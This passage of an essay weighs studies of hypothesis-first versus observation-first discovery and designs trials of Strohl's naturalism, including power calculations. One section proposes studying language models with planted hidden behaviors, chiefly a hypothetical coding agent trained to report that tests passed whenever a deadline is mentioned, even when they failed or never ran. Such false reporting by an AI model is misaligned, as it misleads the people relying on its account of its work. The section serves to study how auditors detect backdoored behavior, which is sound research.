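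Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses found the gorilla (64%), compared with five of the 19 with hypotheses (26%). Yanai and Lercher describe the first group as almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is a ratio of odds (9 to 5 versus 5 to 14). The first group's probability of finding it was about 2.4 times as high.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The reported P value of 0.034 matches a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that hypotheses do harm. A two-sided test gives about 0.04. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, the statisticians Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau calculate that the results are about six times as likely if hypotheses hinder discovery as if they make no difference. Someone who began undecided between the two should end up about 86% confident that hypotheses hinder discovery. The factor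 drops to about three when Wagenmakers and Gronau also allow for the possibility that hypotheses help. They find it plausible that hypotheses hinder discovery and hope for a larger experiment.

The design also has problems. Yanai and Lercher don't say whether they assigned students to the two groups at random. The students with hypotheses also had more to do, so they may have run out of time or felt they had finished after answering three questions. A better comparison would give the other group three tasks that don't involve hypotheses, such as calculating averages. Some students gave up early or never started. This was more common among those with hypotheses, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

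Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected to the idea of exploring data without a hypothesis. Like Popper, they think nobody observes without some expectation, and they count even a vague hunch as a kind of hypothesis. They also think finding a gorilla is nothing like making a discovery, because a gorilla is as irrelevant to a study of walking and weight as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist, and because everyone already knows what a gorilla looks like. They mention a study in which 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. The radiologists would presumably have found the gorilla if asked to look for anything unusual.

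In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher reply that Felin and colleagues define "hypothesis" so broadly that it covers every thought. They use the word for an idea that a researcher sets out to test, and agree that researchers need a great deal of background theory. They explain that the gorilla was only a way to check whether students had plotted the data.

That answer is fair, but it makes the result less useful to Strohl. If people with a hypothesis to test simply forget to plot their data, a rule like "always plot your data first" would quickly solve the problem.

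Both sides also claimed the same episode from the history of biology. Researchers had recorded a current in the heart that behaved so unexpectedly that they called it "funny." Yanai and Lercher treat it as a surprise that nobody had set out to find. *Data bias* (2021), by Felin, Denis Noble and others, answers that the current seemed funny only in the context of an existing model of heart rhythm. Noble had helped build the later theory of the current. The two accounts are compatible, since a theory can make a result surprising without having led anyone to look for it. A test of naturalism therefore only needs to compare people who commit to specific explanations early with people who wait. It doesn't need to settle whether observation without theory is possible.

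### Guessing how a robot tank works

An older experiment suggests that listing explanations first can help. In *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, Dunbar and Klahr (1988) taught 20 undergraduates to program a toy tank called BigTrak. A student could enter commands such as "forward 5" or "fire 2" and watch the tank carry them out. Once the students knew the other keys, they had up to 45 minutes to find out what the "repeat" key did.

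The key always takes a number, and "repeat 3" means "repeat the last three instructions once." At first, 17 of the 20 students assumed that the number was how many times to repeat something. They had to give up that idea to solve the problem, which makes this a small example of a wrong concept. Nineteen of the 20 students succeeded, after an average of about 20 minutes.

They found the rule in two ways. Dunbar and Klahr classified seven students as Theorists, who worked out from earlier results that the number couldn't be a counter and then thought of something else it could be. The other 13 were Experimenters. They also began with hypotheses, but when these failed, they ran an average of six programs without stating a hypothesis, varying the number or the length of the program until one result made the rule clear. This resembles Ampère moving his needle around the wire.

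Dunbar and Klahr then asked ten other students to list every way the key might work before trying it. Five listed the correct rule without having seen the key do anything. All ten went on to solve the problem, in an average of 6.2 minutes.

This counts against the argument that people with a wrong concept need contact with the thing itself to discover the mistake. Seven of the ten switched to the right general idea of the number's role just by thinking. They did have some help. The experimenters told them that other people had proposed a wide variety of answers, then asked what the tank's designers might have considered, and both prompts hint that the obvious answer may be wrong. The 6.2 minutes also excludes the time students spent on their lists, and Dunbar and Klahr don't describe assigning students to the two studies at random.

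The tank is a much simpler subject than procrastination or a language model. Someone designed its repeat key, so a student has a good chance of guessing the rule by thinking about what a designer might do. But the experiment does show that "hypothesis first" can mean either trying to confirm one explanation or writing down ten, and these are very different. Someone trying to confirm one explanation may well miss the gorilla. Writing down ten makes a person less attached to their first idea, which is also the purpose of Strohl's exercise of squinting at stories. A fair test of naturalism should compare it with writing down many explanations.

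### Teaching medical students to look at paintings

There is better evidence that people can learn to observe, at least when the subject is a picture. In *A Randomized Controlled Study of Art Observation Training*, Gurwin, Revere and colleagues (2018) studied 36 first-year medical students, half of whom took a course in observing art. The other half got a free museum membership and no training, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Art of Looking* (2018). Before and after the course, all the students described works of art, retinal photographs, and photographs of the outside of the eye.

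ACP Internist's *An eye for art among medical students* (2018) reports that, across both kinds of medical photograph, scores rose by an average of 12.8 points in the trained group and fell by 5.9 points in the other group. The improvement was about the same for retinas as for the outside of the eye. So the students, most of whom knew little medicine, learned something from paintings that they could use on photographs of eyes. Strohl expects the same kind of transfer from observing newts.

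Nearly a third of the 18.7-point gap comes from the decline in the untrained group. The second test may have been harder, in which case the training raised scores by more than 12.8 points. Or students who missed out on the course may have tried less hard, in which case some of the gap is due to motivation. A comparison group that took an equally long course in something else would help to separate these explanations.

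The students' skill also transferred only between similar tasks, from describing one kind of picture to describing another. A good description of a retina isn't yet a correct diagnosis, and Gurwin and colleagues leave the effect on patients to future studies. The trial didn't test observation of one's own reactions, which an examiner can't check against a photograph. The evidence for naturalism is still like that from most earlier studies of this kind, which, Gurwin told The Pennsylvania Gazette, weren't randomized and mostly had students take a course and then reflect on it.

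### A trial using models with planted behaviors

A language model would be a good subject for a direct test, because researchers can train it to behave in an unusual way and keep the details secret. They would then know the right answer, which nobody does when a person studies their own defensiveness.

Suppose a team trains a coding agent to report that all tests passed whenever the request mentions a deadline, whether the tests passed, failed, or never ran. Every participant starts with the same three transcripts, in which the agent fails a test and then reports success. The obvious guess is that the agent covers up failures, and many other transcripts will seem to confirm it. Someone who looks only at failures may never notice that the agent also reports success when there are no tests.

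The team should also plant some behaviors for which the obvious guess is right, such as always recommending the same database. Strohl recommends the method for cases where people have reason to distrust their concepts, so a trial with only easy behaviors would be unfair to it, while one with only misleading behaviors would favor it. Finally, the team should include models with nothing planted in them. Yanai and Lercher admit that free exploration produces many false leads, and participants told to look for something odd will often think they have found it.

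The trial could then run as follows:

1. A coordinator assigns participants at random to observe first or to hypothesize first.
2. Each person studies three models on separate days, for four hours each. One has a misleading behavior, one has a straightforward behavior, and one has nothing planted. The team doesn't reveal which is which.
3. For the first 90 minutes, people in the observing group read transcripts and write descriptions, but no explanations. People in the other group list as many explanations as they can and begin to test them.
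4. For the remaining two and a half hours, everyone works as they like.
5. Everyone submits a short statement of what the model does and when.

Both groups need the same transcripts, the same number of new runs, and the same access to AI tools. Otherwise, one group could do better by having another model read the transcripts. Some people in the observing group will think of explanations anyway, and Felin and colleagues would say that all of them will. The trial therefore compares two instructions that a research manager could give, but it can't compare people who have hypotheses with people who don't.

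The main outcome is whether a person correctly describes the misleading behavior. Two judges, who don't know which group anyone was in, compare each person's statement with a standard that the team wrote before the trial. For the agent above, a correct statement would mention both the deadline and the report of success. The statements should contain only conclusions, since a page of careful description would reveal the person's group to the judges.

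A second measure needs no judges. Each participant reads 20 new requests and predicts what the model will do, and the team then runs them. Someone who thinks the agent hides its failures will predict an honest report when a job has a deadline and no tests, and will be wrong. The team should also count how many rules people claim to have found in the unaltered models. It shouldn't rely on people's own sense of success, because when Dunbar and Klahr gave the tank to 22 children, 14 were certain they had worked out the key, and only two had.

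If observing first helps only with the misleading behaviors, that would fit the narrower version of Strohl's argument very well. If the people who listed explanations do as well or better on the misleading behaviors too, that would count against the claim that observing first leads to better hypotheses, at least over a few hours.

Three months later, everyone gets one more model and no instructions about how to begin. The records will show who still reads before explaining, and the judges can see whether those people are more successful. This comparison is weaker because people chose their own approach, so the fair comparison is still between the groups the coordinator originally assigned.

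### How many people would it take?

Suppose that half of the people who hypothesize first find the misleading behavior, and that the team wants to be able to detect an increase to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.75 − 0.50)²

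The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle part measures how much yes-or-no results vary by luck, and the last part is the square of the difference the team hopes to detect. This works out to 7.84 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0625, or about 55 people per group. A common variant of the formula gives 58.

With 33 people, as in the gorilla experiment, the team would have roughly a one in three chance of detecting the same difference. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 60% versus 50%, would require far more people, about 385 in each group.

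If a quarter of each group leaves the study, the team could recruit 74 people per group and analyze the 55 or so who remain. But people may leave one group because its instructions are more tedious, and those who stay may then be unusually determined. It is safer to count everyone who leaves as not having found the behavior. The expected success rates then fall to about 56% and 38%, and the team needs about 108 people per group.

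The team should also use several misleading behaviors and divide the participants among them. If everybody studied the agent with the deadlines, the experiment could show only that observing first helps people understand that agent, even with a thousand participants.

### Can a short trial test a practice that takes months?

Strohl could reasonably object that 90 minutes of reading transcripts isn't naturalism. The first stages of a study can take weeks, and Strohl warns at the start of *Intro to Naturalism* that if readers move too quickly, "we'll miss each other completely." A trial like the one above would test only whether people should describe before they explain. If it found no difference, the three-month course might still work. If observing first did help, that would support Strohl's general approach, but it would also suggest that people can get some of the benefit in an afternoon.

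To test the course itself, researchers could invite people to apply for training in how to investigate unfamiliar things, then assign the applicants at random to three groups:

| Group | Training | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalism, spread out | 36 hours of Strohl's exercises | Three hours a week for 12 weeks |
| Naturalism, compressed | The same 36 hours of exercises | All in the twelfth week |
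| Experimental design | 36 hours on forming and testing hypotheses | Three hours a week for 12 weeks |

In week 13, everyone takes two tests, then new versions of both six months later. In the first, they describe an unfamiliar animal while watching it on video, and judges compare the descriptions with a list of details that zoologists made beforehand. In the second, they investigate models with planted behaviors. The first test measures whether the training improves observation, and the second measures whether any improvement carries over to something like research. If the spread-out group does no better than the compressed group on either test, the weeks of waiting probably weren't necessary.

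Comparing naturalism with a course in experimental design is a harder test than comparing it with a waiting list, as the study of the three-month meditation retreat did. People on a waiting list get no teacher, practice or company, so almost any decent course might do better. The researchers should also have several people teach the naturalism groups, preferably without Strohl, to answer Raemon's question about how much of the technique is just Strohl. They should include everyone in the results, even those who can't make sense of the exercises.

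If a quarter of the people dropped out and the researchers analyzed only the rest, they would need to recruit about 222 people, around nine times as many as took the nature course in 2021. They could start with a pilot of 36, the size of the art study. It could detect only a very large effect, but it would show how many people finish and whether anyone can follow the exercises without Strohl there to explain them.

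Even the full trial would not answer one of Felin and colleagues' objections. A planted behavior, like the gorilla, is something that somebody has already thought of and hidden. Researchers who study a new model don't know whether there is anything to find, or whether they have a word for it. To get closer to that situation, people from all three groups could spend a week with a newly released model and submit dated notes on anything unusual. A year later, judges who don't know who wrote which notes could check how many of the observations other researchers had since confirmed. Many of the notes would describe things that nobody had studied, so the judges might have only a handful to score.
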